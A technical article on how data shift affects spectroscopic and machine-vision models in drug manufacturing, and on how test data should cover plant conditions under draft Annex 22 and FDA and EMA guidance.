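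Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), writing about clinical models in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. In a plant the two often change together, so the wider definition is more useful here. They also point out that tests for covariate shift assume an unchanged P(Y|X), which usually can't be verified without an explicit test. A drug maker would need laboratory results on new samples for that test.

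A change in production is hardest to notice when it affects the outcome a model predicts but not the model's inputs. For example, if a new lot of binder dissolves more slowly but changes none of the inputs to Vertex's dissolution model, the model will return the same estimates as before. Those estimates will be wrong, and checking the inputs cannot reveal the error.

### Four hard cases

Real events rarely fit a single definition. The answers below depend on what the calibration set contained and on how the laboratory defines the true value.

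| Event | Inputs, P(X) | Mix of answers, P(Y) | Relation, P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film on the probe window | Changes | Same | Changes wherever old and new spectra overlap |
| Coarser filler from a new supplier | Changes | Same | Same if the spectrum shows particle size separately from drug content |
| Humid tablets | Changes | Depends on the unit of measurement | May change |
| New cell line | Changes | Usually changes | May change |

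A film of powder on the probe window can cause concept shift even though the blend itself has not changed. If the film adds as much signal as two extra percentage points of drug, a blend at 98% of target produces the spectrum that a blend at 100% used to produce. An engineer can spot the change if the film absorbs light at wavelengths where the drug does not, because the new spectra look unlike any earlier ones. But if the film's spectrum resembles the drug's, the new spectra look exactly like those of a slightly stronger blend.

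With a coarser filler, light travels further through the particles before it scatters back, so absorbance rises over much of the spectrum. If the calibration set included both coarse and fine powder, the model may have learned to separate particle size from drug content. If it included only fine powder, the model had no data on how the spectrum relates to drug content in coarse powder. Its estimates may therefore be wrong under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their true relation to drug content stays the same.

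Whether moisture changes the correct answer for a tablet depends on how the laboratory reports drug content. A 600 mg tablet that takes up 12 mg of water contains the same amount of drug, but the drug's share of the weight falls by about 2%. If the laboratory reports milligrams per tablet, P(Y) is unchanged. If it reports percentage by weight, the correct value falls, and a model that still predicts 100% is wrong.

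Cells from a new cell line may consume glucose at a different rate, which changes the range of concentrations. They may also release other substances, whose Raman peaks can overlap those of glucose. Operators can detect the change from the spectra, but they can't tell from the spectra which estimates are now wrong.

### Materials and humidity

A new lot of raw material changes the data suddenly, though the change is more gradual on a continuous line because some of the old lot remains in the hopper. A difference in particle size mostly tilts or raises the whole spectrum, while a difference in chemical composition adds or removes peaks, which smoothing and rescaling are less able to correct.

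Humidity acts within hours, and its effects can reverse. Water absorbs strongly near 1450 and 1940 nm. The bands Vertex chose for Trikafta exclude the first peak but include the second, so water can still affect the readings. *Effect of moisture variation on the robustness of NIR spectroscopy-based calibration models* (European Pharmaceutical Review, 2021) describes NIR spectroscopy as extremely susceptible to ambient humidity. The study examined two kinds of model that identify finished medicines. One computes a hit quality index, which scores how closely a spectrum matches a stored one. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each spectrum to a few numbers and checks whether they fall among those of the known product.

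A common form of the hit quality index is

index = (a·b)² ÷ [(a·a)(b·b)]

where a·b means multiplying the two spectra wavelength by wavelength and adding up the results. Suppose the stored spectrum of a dry tablet has readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at three wavelengths, and water raises the last reading to 0.4. The index falls from 1 to 0.983. With a limit of 0.99, the software would reject a genuine medicine. A looser limit would accept the humid tablet, but it might also accept a different product with a similar spectrum.

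Chemists can instead calibrate a sensor across a range of humidities. For *Moisture Behavior of Pharmaceutical Powder during the Tableting Process*, researchers left powder overnight at six relative humidities from 25% to 97%, then pressed it into tablets by hand to calibrate an NIR moisture sensor. They used very low pressure because high pressure can warm the powder. They then used the sensor on machine-pressed tablets. This calibration covers humidity well but introduces a different shift, since a machine-pressed tablet may be denser and reflect light differently.

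### Instruments, operators and recipes

Instruments change slowly as a lamp ages over months, and suddenly when a technician replaces it. *From optical architectures to actual deployment* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a review of infrared instruments across industry, lists dirty windows, unstable lamp voltage, temperature drift and vibration among the causes of distorted spectra. The effect of warming depends on the type of instrument. If an instrument selects wavelengths with sound waves in a crystal, the wavelengths drift by 0.15 to 0.2 nm per degree Celsius, so a room that warms by 10 degrees shifts every peak by up to 2 nm. The same warming shifts peaks by less than 0.1 nm in an instrument with fixed filters.

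Some designs cancel part of the disturbance. A simple moisture meter compares the light at a wavelength that water absorbs with the light at a reference wavelength:

absorbance = K × log(reference light ÷ measured light)

If a weak lamp reduces the light by 10% at both wavelengths, the ratio between the two stays the same, but if a film on the window reduces it by 10% only at the measured wavelength, the absorbance rises by 0.046 (with K = 1 and base-10 logarithms). For a drug model with a local sensitivity of 50 points per absorbance unit, that rise would cause an error of 2.3 points.

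In Raman measurements, fluorescence bends the baseline, bubbles and cells scatter the light, and differences between instruments shift the peaks. Cells multiply over days, so their effect grows during a run, while a bubble may affect only a single spectrum.

A different instrument can also be less precise, even with its own calibration. *Testing the Limits of a Portable NIR Spectrometer* reports that a portable device measured three drugs in powder blends within tolerance limits of ±10%. A bench-top device had stayed within ±5% for two of them, ibuprofen and paracetamol, on the same calibration and validation samples. Moving a model from the laboratory to the production line can therefore reduce accuracy even if the powder stays the same.

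Operators affect both the spectra and the reference values used in calibration. A technician who seats a probe at a slightly different angle changes the spectrum, and one who leaves a cell-culture sample standing before analysis changes the reference value for glucose, because the cells keep consuming it. Such differences can come and go depending on who is working. There is little published evidence on how large these effects are in drug plants.

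A recipe change differs in that the plant knows about it beforehand, through change control. It takes effect at once and can change the inputs, the mix of answers, and the relation between inputs and answers. A new feeding plan for a cell culture is also a recipe change, even when the ingredients stay the same.

### Training on one cell culture and testing on the others

The most detailed evidence from drug production concerns cell cultures. In *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring*, Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025) measured how well a Raman model carries over between runs. The drug maker CSL supplied data from 34 runs of about two weeks each in 5-litre tanks, with some differences in cell line, starting medium and feed. The probe usually recorded a spectrum every 45 minutes, but laboratory values for glucose, lactate and seven other quantities came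 only once or twice a day. Each run therefore gave about 14 to 28 training points, each with 3,325 channels.

The researchers trained a model on one run and tested it on another, for every pair of runs. To compare runs, they divided the average error by the range of the laboratory values. For lactate, the low errors came from pairs of runs in the same experiment, in which up to four tanks ran side by side with similar settings. For all nine quantities, models trained on runs from the same experiment were significantly better than models trained on runs with a different feed and starting medium.

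Those good results would not help a plant much, because sister runs finish at the same time, so one cannot supply training data for the other. Among the remaining models, a shared feed medium generally helped more than a shared starting medium. Peng and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it did not separate the effects of the media from those of other differences, such as feeding plans.

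CSL also supplied data from two later runs that used a new cell line, a new feed and a new feeding pattern, with glucose kept well above its earlier levels.

The glucose model, trained on the 34 earlier runs and then left unchanged, had an average error of 6.3% of the range on held-out earlier batches, but 20.8% and 17.3% on the two new runs. For lactate, the error rose from 4.8% to 20.1% and 23.1%. The cell line, feed and feeding pattern all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them increased the error.

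Training on more earlier runs did not reliably reduce error. Two other types of model, each trained on a single earlier run and not updated, had glucose errors of only 9 to 12% on the new runs, but they predicted lactate less accurately than the model trained on all 34 runs.

Peng and colleagues repeated the pairwise test on 100 simulated penicillin batches, and the models transferred much better. All the batches came from the same simulation and differed mainly in control strategy: a fixed recipe, human operators or automatic control based on Raman spectra. Models still did significantly better on batches with the control strategy they were trained on, and they transferred poorly both to and from batches with simulated faults. Models may transfer well in a simulation simply because it leaves out many of the differences between real batches.

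### Changes of scale, instrument and site

Development laboratories calibrate models in small vessels because large runs are expensive. In *On-line glucose monitoring by near infrared spectroscopy during the scale up steps*, researchers built a near-infrared glucose model from shake-flask data and applied it to five runs at 5,000 litres. On the flasks, the calibration error was below 1.5 mM (about 0.27 g/L) and R², the share of variation the model explains, was above 0.97. On the large tanks, the predictions scattered so widely that the researchers judged that the model could not be transferred.

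The problem was that the spectra differed between the flasks and the tanks. The glucose concentrations did not explain it, because the flasks had covered the full range found in the tanks. The researchers had even tuned the model's settings on the tank data, which should have made the result look better than it otherwise would have.

A change of scale usually also brings a change of instrument. In *Variable-specific preprocessing enables cross-scale transferable Raman models from high-throughput bioreactor data*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) calibrated models on 23 batches from mini-bioreactors and tested them on five batches from 5-litre tanks. The mini-bioreactor system took 10 scans of 30 seconds on samples beside the reactor, while the tank system took 75 scans of 10 seconds through a probe in the tank. They report that choosing the preprocessing separately for each quantity improved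 the transfer. But they chose it by its results on those same five batches, so the improvement may be smaller on new batches.

Large-scale runs can also lack the events that matter. *Limits and benefits of unsupervised transfer learning for Raman spectroscopy-based bioprocess monitoring* (Hüpfl, Umprecht and colleagues, 2026) examines a bacterial process that moved from tanks of 50 and 150 litres to one of 14,000 litres. After the start of a run, glucose should stay at zero, and a rise may mean that the bacteria are in trouble. A model trained on normal runs therefore has few examples of raised glucose, and a failing run changes the distribution of glucose values, P(Y), when the estimate matters most.

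Some models do work on data unlike those they learned from. *Generic Chemometric Models for Metabolite Concentration Prediction Based on Raman Spectra* pooled spectra from four industrial sites, with several cell lines and media. The study tested the models on a medium measured with a different spectrometer and on a culture of a new host cell line. In that medium, the error was below 6% for glucose, lactate and glutamine but 16% for glutamate, which had been scarce in the calibration samples. The medium was a series of prepared dilutions, an easier test than a living culture, but the result still suggests that having varied calibration data can matter more than having data that closely match one particular plant.

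Few companies have that much variety for a single product. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) notes that products move between sites during their lifetime, which leaves only a short history at each.

### Shift without sensitivity, and sensitivity without shift

A shift in the data does harm only if the estimate and the truth move by different amounts:

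new error = old error + change in estimate − change in true value

The film on the probe window raises the estimate by two points without changing the true value, so a less sensitive model would have a smaller error. Lower sensitivity would not help with the slow-dissolving binder, which changes the true value but not the estimate.

A very smooth model can also fail when it has to extrapolate, that is, to give estimates outside the range of its calibration data. Suppose a detector's reading rises by 0.1 for each g/L of glucose up to 4 g/L, and by only 0.05 for each g/L above that. A model calibrated below 4 g/L learns the rule

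glucose = 10 × reading

At a true 8 g/L, the reading is 0.6 and the model estimates 6 g/L, which is 2 g/L too low. This error occurs even though the model's sensitivity is the same everywhere and small disturbances do little harm. The opposite failure can occur without a noticeable shift. A tiny change at one wavelength could put the earlier two-wavelength calibration off by a full point, even for a sample from the middle of its range.

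The type of model determines how its estimates behave outside the range of the training data. A linear model extends its straight line, which works as long as the true relation stays straight. A tree-based model sorts samples into groups and adds up constants learned for each group, so its estimates level off near the edge of the data. If the calibration tablets contained 90 to 110% of target, a tree-based model may estimate about 110% for a tablet that contains 120%.

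### Simple and complex models on 66 data sets

*Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (Reiter, Cornet and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 66 near-infrared data sets, largely from crops and food. The models predicted a quantity, such as moisture, protein or starch, in 54 of the data sets and a class in the other 12. The newest model was TabPFN, a neural network that its developers pretrained on about 100 million artificial data sets. It takes the calibration samples as part of its input and needs no further fitting.

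TabPFN, with preprocessing chosen for each data set, had the best average rank for predicting quantities, 1.8 out of six. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, was second at 3.1, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. PLS had an average rank of 4.1 and a convolutional neural network 4.6.

The researchers then looked at two groups of difficult test samples. The first was spectra that lay unusually far from the calibration spectra, which appeared in 48 of the 54 test sets. TabPFN remained the best model on these overall, but its lead shrank. Ridge regression also slipped, while PLS, the convolutional network and the tree-based model CatBoost rose slightly. Model simplicity alone does not explain this pattern, since ridge regression is linear and slipped while a neural network improved.

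In 23 sets, some samples had true values outside the calibration range. On these samples, every other model's performance worsened relative to PLS. Ridge regression and TabPFN with preprocessing stayed closest to PLS, while CatBoost, the convolutional network and TabPFN on raw spectra fell further behind. This is consistent with how linear and tree-based models extrapolate. The comparison is only relative to PLS, which may also have been inaccurate on these samples.

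Results on the cell-culture data were similarly mixed. When Peng and colleagues trained on a single CSL run, support vector regression, a method that explicitly limits its own complexity, was part of the best combination for six of the nine quantities. XGBoost, a more complex tree-based method, performed worst on the simulated penicillin data. PLS also did poorly there because it could not follow a change in the second half of the process. The PLS error was 4.3% of the range, compared with 0.9% for support vector regression.

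XGBoost then did best for six of nine quantities on data from 106 AstraZeneca cultures, where the task was to predict the next measurement from earlier laboratory values instead of spectra. A simple model is a sensible first choice for a few dozen spectra, but the results do not support a general rule that simple models stay accurate when the data shift.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour after a shift

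Two models can have the same test score but rely on different signals. In the earlier example of chance correlation, the model predicted drug content from the filler. On tablets made like the calibration tablets, its predictions exactly match those of a model that measures the drug's own absorption.

If binder replaces some of the filler, only the drug-based model stays accurate. If instead a new dye absorbs in the drug's band as strongly as 1 mg of drug, the drug-based model overestimates the drug content by 1 mg and the filler-based model is accurate. The original test could not have distinguished between the two models, and which is better depends on how the production data shift.

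Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several quite different models are equally acceptable given the data and the test. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers with the same design and training data. They differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They performed practically the same on the standard test, but their results varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred or otherwise corrupted images.

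The same thing happened with models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. On images from a camera type absent from training, accuracy varied more with the random seed than it did on the standard test. A drug plant that replaces an inspection camera faces much the same situation, although these experiments did not include a drug plant.

PLS has no random seed, so the same data and settings always give the same model, but the chemist's choices can have an effect similar to a seed's. For each data set, Reiter and colleagues tried 60 preprocessing procedures, each with 1 to 30 weighted sums, for a total of 1,800 candidate models. No single procedure was best across the data sets. A chemist usually keeps the candidate with the lowest error and discards the rest, including some that were almost as good. Running several of these close candidates on spectra from a second instrument or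 a new lot of filler would show how far their estimates diverge, without any laboratory work.

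## Which plant conditions the test data should cover

Nobody can compare models on a new lot of filler without spectra from that lot. Likewise, the final test can reveal a weakness only under conditions that the test samples include, so a developer has to choose those conditions before collecting the samples.

### A tablet model that read low in the production environment

Researchers from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez and the drug maker Janssen ran into this problem in *Assessment of Robustness for a Near-Infrared Concentration Model for Real-Time Release Testing*. They wanted an NIR model to measure the drug content of tablets from a continuous line as part of real-time release, in which measurements made during production replace laboratory tests on the finished batch.

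They prepared seven blends with drug contents from 70 to 130% of target, pressed them into tablets on laboratory equipment and built a PLS model from the NIR spectra. On an independent set of tablets, the RMSEP was below 1.5% of label claim at every concentration. But the model's estimates dropped when tablets had been exposed to the production environment. Water from the surroundings replaces solvent molecules in the drug's crystals, which changes the tablets' spectra but does not affect their quality.

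After the researchers removed the wavelengths where O–H bonds absorb, the model gave accurate estimates for up to 113 hours after pressing. They also added tablets from the continuous line to the calibration set. The updated model agreed closely with HPLC on three production runs with different lots of drug and excipients. Because the researchers made both changes before testing these runs, the results don't show how much the production tablets contributed. Three runs are also few compared with a year of production.

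The original samples covered a range of 60 percentage points in drug content, far wider than a working line should ever produce, but this did not make the model any more robust to moisture. Leaving some test tablets in the production room for a few days would probably have revealed the fault and taken little effort.

### The case for coverage

A test estimates a model's performance only for conditions like those it sampled. If production takes place under k different conditions, then

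overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

where w is each condition's share of production and e is the error rate under that condition. A test with no samples from condition 2 provides no estimate of e₂, however many samples it has from condition 1.

Chemical knowledge can justify taking fewer test samples from a plant condition, but it is a poor reason to take none. A drug absorbs the same wavelengths in every building, so a model based on sound chemistry sometimes does not need a test in each one. For example, the Raman models built from four sites' pooled spectra worked fairly well on a medium measured with a different spectrometer. But a model that responds to the filler instead of the drug can also pass the original test, and only samples in which the amounts of filler and drug vary separately will reveal the error.

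Plants also vary in ways that nobody has listed. For example, a supplier may change a drying step without telling its customers. Draft Annex 22 calls for test data covering the "full sample space". In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) argued that, read literally, this means testing every possible input, which is often not feasible. It proposed "the full range of the intended use" instead, including relevant common, rare and edge cases. ISPE's wording is better, but developers would still have to find unlisted variation themselves.

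The best available way to cover unlisted causes is to collect some of the test samples over a long period of ordinary production, when those causes occur at their natural frequency. Suppose one day in 100 has an unusual condition and the days are independent. The chance of including at least one such day in n days of sampling is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 45% for 60 days and 92% for 250 days. Real conditions come in clusters, so 60 days of sampling in summer provide little information about winter.

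An average error rate can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. Suppose one line makes 95% of the tablets and a second line makes the other 5%, and the model misclassifies 1% of tablets from the first line and 20% from the second. The overall error rate is 1.95%. If the second line later makes half of the tablets, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, even though the error rate on each line hasn't changed.

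Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes such a case. A drug maker used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from procedure that a plant must record and investigate. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Deviations there lacked the words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", and it rated them all medium or low, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved the ratings one at a time, and each looked plausible. The company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account, without figures, and the tool classified text instead of measuring a product, but the mechanism would be the same for a spectral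 model.

Dividing results into more subgroups makes it more likely that at least one will look bad by chance. If each of 20 subgroups has a 5% chance of doing so, and they are independent, the chance that at least one will is 64%. A developer can limit this problem by choosing a few subgroups in advance, for stated reasons, and by retesting a suspicious one on new samples. The overall error rate can't replace subgroup results, because errors that all come from one lot of filler end up in the same few batches, and the company has to decide separately whether to release each batch.

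Test data should therefore cover the intended conditions, and developers should report results by subgroup. The main argument against this is cost, since every added condition takes powder, machine time and laboratory work. A company that can't afford to test the full range should narrow the intended use, for instance by using the model only with filler from the two suppliers covered by its tests.

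### What draft Annex 22 asks for

Sections 3 to 5 of PIC/S's draft, which is not yet in force, follow much the same reasoning. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported about 1,300 comments in February 2026 and expected a final text by the end of the year.

The first step is to describe the input sample space, which is the full range of inputs for the model's intended use, including "all common and rare variations". The description must also identify limitations and inputs that could be wrong or biased. On a tablet line, a wrong input might be a spectrum of an empty feed frame, and a biased set might contain only spectra from the day shift. A process expert is responsible for the description, which must be approved before acceptance testing begins.

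Where applicable, the company then divides this space into subgroups. PIC/S suggests grouping by the model's decision (such as "accept" or "reject"), by site or equipment, by characteristics of the material, and by the type and severity of defects. Acceptance criteria may differ between subgroups. A cracked vial may no longer be sterile, so a company might require a higher detection rate for cracks than for scratches.

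The criteria must also be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. PIC/S calls this rule "no decrease", and to meet it the plant must measure how well its current process works. ISPE commented that a direct comparison may be impossible if using AI changes the process itself.

Suppose an NIR probe replaces laboratory tests on tablets, and a feeder fault affects 10 minutes of a 10-hour run. If the laboratory tests ten random tablets from the run, there is about a 15% chance that at least one comes from the faulty period. A probe that records a spectrum every four seconds takes 150 spectra during the fault. The laboratory's HPLC test may measure any one tablet more accurately, but the probe is much more likely to detect the fault. Whether the probe performs worse than the laboratory tests therefore depends on whether the company compares measurement error or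 the chance of detecting bad material.

PIC/S wants the test data to be representative, to include every subgroup and to be large enough to calculate the metrics for each one. The labels, which give the true answers, need to be very accurate, and a company can establish this through several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. Accurate labels matter most when defects are rare. If 10 of 1,000 vials are defective and an inspector wrongly labels 1% of the good vials as defective, the test set will have about 20 vials labelled defective. A perfect camera will then appear to miss half of them.

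Exclusions from the test data must be documented and "fully justified". ISPE prefers "justified using a risk-based approach" because it finds "fully" unclear. Either version should make it harder to drop awkward samples. In the earlier example of 500 samples, deleting the one from the unusual lot would remove the only sign of brittleness. PIC/S also advises against generating test data or labels, for example with generative AI, and expects a full justification from companies that do.

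The draft allows for less testing when a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's performance, as it would for any manual process. Bhandari's case is a reason to use this option cautiously, because people who approve one output at a time may not notice that the model performs poorly on a subgroup.

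### Guidance on near-infrared methods

FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) and EMA's *Guideline on the use of near infrared spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry* (2014) give more practical detail on the conditions to include. Both allow a company to take a different approach if the company can justify it.

FDA recommends running the final test on independent samples that cover the range of operating conditions expected in commercial production. These samples should come from commercial-scale batches or from batches that represent the commercial process. For calibration, FDA recommends using materials from several vendors or manufacturing lots, and including samples with drug contents beyond the specification limits so that the model can characterise tablets outside those limits. Including spectra from several instruments of the same type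 makes it easier to extend the model to a new instrument or site.

Production rarely supplies enough variation in drug content, so FDA accepts additional laboratory-made samples if they physically resemble production tablets. The Janssen case shows how easily the two can still differ, because tablets may change after pressing. FDA also suggests comparing the errors on the calibration samples and the external test samples. A significant gap may mean that the two sets differ, but the comparison can reveal a difference between laboratory and plant only if the external samples come from the plant.

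FDA lets developers either measure spectra under different environmental conditions or keep those conditions constant. Keeping them constant requires fewer tests but restricts the model's use. If a chemist calibrates a model at 40% relative humidity, the plant must keep the room near 40% or test the model at other levels.

EMA starts with a risk assessment. A company considers each known variable that could affect the spectrum and uses data to show that the variable either has an insignificant effect or is controlled. EMA's examples include some that are easy to forget, such as sample age, powder flow past the probe and the cleanliness of the probe's window. EMA also suggests collecting samples over an extended period to capture process variation.

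EMA also asks companies to check every spectrum statistically before applying the model. If a spectrum lies outside the range for which the company calibrated and validated the model, EMA considers it poor scientific practice to apply the model anyway. The check gives some protection in conditions that the test data missed, but it would not catch a film on the probe window whose spectrum looks like that of extra drug.

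Broad testing can also reduce regulatory filings later. In the EU, changes within the approved scope of an NIR procedure fall under GMP alone, while changes outside it require a variation, a formal change to the medicine's marketing authorisation. An addendum from EMA (2024) illustrates this with a fictitious method for uncoated tablets that averages 150 scans. The company may switch to 100 or 200 scans without a variation if its robustness studies covered those numbers. It may replace the spectrophotometer with another from the same vendor if reproducibility tests support this. Moving the measurements from beside the line to on the line falls outside the scope.

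The addendum belongs to Revision 3, which EMA's *Use of near infrared spectroscopy (NIRS) by the pharmaceutical industry* lists as the current version. The draft annex is more explicit than FDA's guidance about testing subgroups. The NIR documents are more useful to an engineer who wants to know what might vary.

Both agencies' NIR guidance refers to Q2(R1), a guideline on validating analytical procedures from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on technical standards. FDA noted that Q2(R1) does not address some characteristics unique to NIR. In November 2023, ICH replaced Q2(R1) with Q2(R2) and added Q14, a guideline on developing analytical procedures.

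ICH's guideline on continuous manufacturing, Q13, dates from November 2022. According to EMA's overview of comments on the draft, the industry association EuropaBio asked for the guideline to address models used in process measurement, or at least refer to other guidelines on them, arguing that such models are integral to continuous manufacturing. In its 2023 discussion paper, FDA acknowledged that there were few industry standards and little FDA guidance for developing and validating models that affect product quality.

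### A coverage plan for a tablet line

A hypothetical plant has two tablet lines, each with an NIR probe in the feed frame. The team lists everything that could change a spectrum, using EMA's examples, maintenance records and operators' experience. It then scores each possible cause from 1 to 3 on three questions and multiplies the scores.

| Source of variation | How often it changes | Effect on the estimate | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
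|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot of filler | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Humidity | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Production line and its probe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Fill level of the feed frame | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Angle of the probe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New lamp | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The team can take the frequency scores from production records. To score the effect on the estimate, it can measure a few tablets under altered conditions or run altered spectra through the model. The products of these scores are only a rough guide, because a rare but serious event can have a low product. It is safer to test every source that scores 3 for effect, whatever its product. Here the team puts the top four sources into a joint plan and tests the probe angle and the lamp separately, by measuring the same reference tablets before and after maintenance.

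The team next chooses which levels to test. For humidity, it takes dry, moderate and humid conditions from the plant's own records, with test points near the edges of the usual range. Two levels would not show whether the error changes nonlinearly between them. The team also tests three fill levels.

Choosing material lots takes more thought than choosing process settings, because an engineer cannot set a lot's properties directly. The first four lots in the warehouse may be nearly alike, so the team should use supplier data to pick a fine lot, a coarse one, a moist one and a typical one. A good result then supports using later lots with properties in that range, though a later lot could still be unusual in some other way.

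Four lots, three humidity bands, two lines and three fill levels give

4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations

and that is at a single drug content. Because accept/reject decisions are most fragile near the limits, the team also needs tablets near 95 and 105% of target. Making these as separate runs would triple the number to 216. It is cheaper to step the drug feeder through the three contents within each run, since a feeder setting changes in minutes and the humidity of a room does not.

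A designed experiment selects a subset of the combinations systematically. In the 12-run plan below, every pair of levels from different factors occurs at least once.

| Filler lot | Dry | Moderate | Humid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine) | low fill, line 1 | medium fill, line 2 | high fill, line 1 |
| B (coarse) | medium fill, line 1 | high fill, line 2 | low fill, line 2 |
| C (moist) | high fill, line 2 | low fill, line 1 | medium fill, line 2 |
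| D (typical) | low fill, line 2 | high fill, line 1 | medium fill, line 1 |

No plan with fewer than 12 runs could do this, because the four lots and three humidity bands alone form 12 pairs. The team can report the error separately for each lot (three runs), humidity band (four runs), fill level (four runs) and line (six runs). Working out how many independent samples each figure needs is a separate calculation.

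Twelve runs are too few to estimate all the interactions between factors. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, for example if humidity distorts the spectra of a fine filler but not those of a coarse one. The average effects of the four factors require 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 numbers plus a baseline, and 12 runs are enough to estimate these nine. The interactions between pairs of factors require another 23, for a total of 32.

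Suppose the reading is 3 points low in the run with lot B in humid air. The cause could be the combination of lot B and humid air, the low fill level on line 2, or several factors together. This ambiguity is tolerable in an acceptance test because the team has seen the error and can add runs to find the cause.

Errors that appear only when three conditions combine are more worrying. The plan includes only 12 of the 36 combinations of lot, humidity and fill level. If the fine powder of lot A sticks to the probe window only in humid air at medium fill, none of the 12 runs will show it. Testing all 36 combinations, with the lines alternating, would close this gap, but it would take three times as many runs and still leave out half of the original 72.

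Designers of experiments commonly assume that such three-way effects are small. That is reasonable for many physical processes but less so for a brittle model, whose errors may be concentrated in one corner of its input space. So the team should add any combination of conditions that operators consider troublesome, even if the design omits it.

If all the humid runs take place in August, a change in the lamp that month will look like an effect of humidity. Spreading the runs for each humidity band over several weeks reduces this risk. The plan covers only variation that someone thought of, so the test data should also include ordinary production samples from a longer period.

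### Rare defects in vial inspection

A tablet line can make weak and strong tablets on request, but an inspection camera has to detect defects that almost never occur. Missing them can have serious consequences. Visible particles accounted for 33% of FDA's recall notices for sterile injectable drugs between 2017 and 2021, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025). Other typical defects include wrong fill volumes, discoloured liquid, collapsed freeze-dried cakes, cracked glass and leaking or missing stoppers.

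Suppose one vial in 10,000 is cracked. A plant would have to produce a million vials, on average, to collect 100 cracked ones, and these might all come from the same faulty machine. Overall accuracy is useless here, since a camera that accepted every vial would be 99.99% accurate on cracks. Saved rejects, like the images of freeze-dried vials in the ISPE project described earlier, are an obvious source of examples, but an old machine's rejects do not include the defects it missed.

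Companies can also stage defects, for instance by cracking glass or putting a particle of known size into a good vial. The labels are then certain, and companies can produce examples of every combination of defect type and severity. But the model may learn to detect signs of the staging instead of the defect. If a technician opens each vial to insert a particle, for example, the model may respond to a slightly displaced stopper. To check for this, companies can open and reseal some good vials without adding anything. If the model rejects these more often than untouched good vials, it is probably reacting to the handling.

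Another check is to see which parts of the image influence the decision. In *Building Confidence in Machine Learning Models*, Salami and Skomski (2023) ask how far to trust neural networks that analyse images of particles in pharmaceutical samples, and argue that confidence may require more than accuracy on test data. They use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output, to understand a model's limits and anticipate its failures. On a vial line, if a map of these contributions highlighted the stopper when the defect was a particle in the liquid, that would be a warning that the model may be using the wrong part of the image.

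Synthetic images are even cheaper. Software can paste a crack onto a picture of a good vial, or a generative model can produce the whole picture. Such images may be useful for training, but as test data they show only whether the camera detects software-drawn cracks. Suppose a test has 980 synthetic defects, of which the camera detects 98%, and 20 real ones, of which it detects 70%. The combined detection rate is 97.4%, which is almost useless for judging how well the camera detects real cracks. A developer who uses both kinds should report the results separately and base the acceptance decision on those for real defects.

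Gassenbauer explains that Annex 1 of the EU's GMP guide, which covers sterile medicines, requires automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection. In a 2023 industry survey he cites, around half of 172 manufacturing sites still inspected manually for particles and container defects, so many plants could measure their own manual baseline. The baseline should be broken down by type of defect.

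| Defect | Share of defects in the test | Caught by inspectors | Caught by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Crack | 30% | 95% | 96% |
| Discoloured liquid | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 79.5% | 88.8% |

The camera is better overall but clearly worse at detecting discoloured liquid. The "no decrease" rule in draft Annex 22 does not specify whether the comparison applies to the average or to each subgroup. A cautious company would apply it to each subgroup, and might keep inspectors or a separate colour sensor to check for discoloured liquid.

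Detection rates also mean little without the false-reject rate at the same setting. A developer can make almost any camera catch more defects by setting it to reject more vials, but in a batch of 100,000, each extra percentage point of false rejects discards about 1,000 good ones. Gassenbauer's review concludes that neural networks can reduce inspection errors, given sound data governance and risk management. However, few publications report both rates for commercial lines, and rates from another company's products would not replace a plant's own comparison.

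### Simulated and deliberately disturbed runs

Some conditions are too rare, too expensive or too risky to wait for. An engineer can create them on the real line by running moist powder, changing the fill level abruptly or placing a thin film on the probe window, then discard the product. The disturbed run produces real spectra, and HPLC on the tablets provides the reference values. Such a run is the best substitute for a rare event if the artificial disturbance resembles the natural one. Powder moistened overnight in a tray, for example, may not behave like powder that absorbed water slowly during storage.

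Simulated disturbances cost much less. Software can tilt a baseline, shift a spectrum by 1 nm or add the measured spectrum of a film to thousands of existing spectra. Each original spectrum already has a reference value, so no new laboratory work is needed as long as the disturbance would not change the drug content. The method is less reliable for changes in particle size or packing, because these alter the path of light through the powder and software cannot reproduce their effect by adding a fixed pattern.

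A failure in simulation is more informative than a success. If a realistic shift of 1 nm moves the estimate by four points, the developer has found a weakness and can confirm it on the instrument. If the estimate hardly moves, the developer knows only that the model tolerates the disturbances programmed into the simulation. Models may have transferred so well between the simulated penicillin batches because those batches also varied only in programmed ways.

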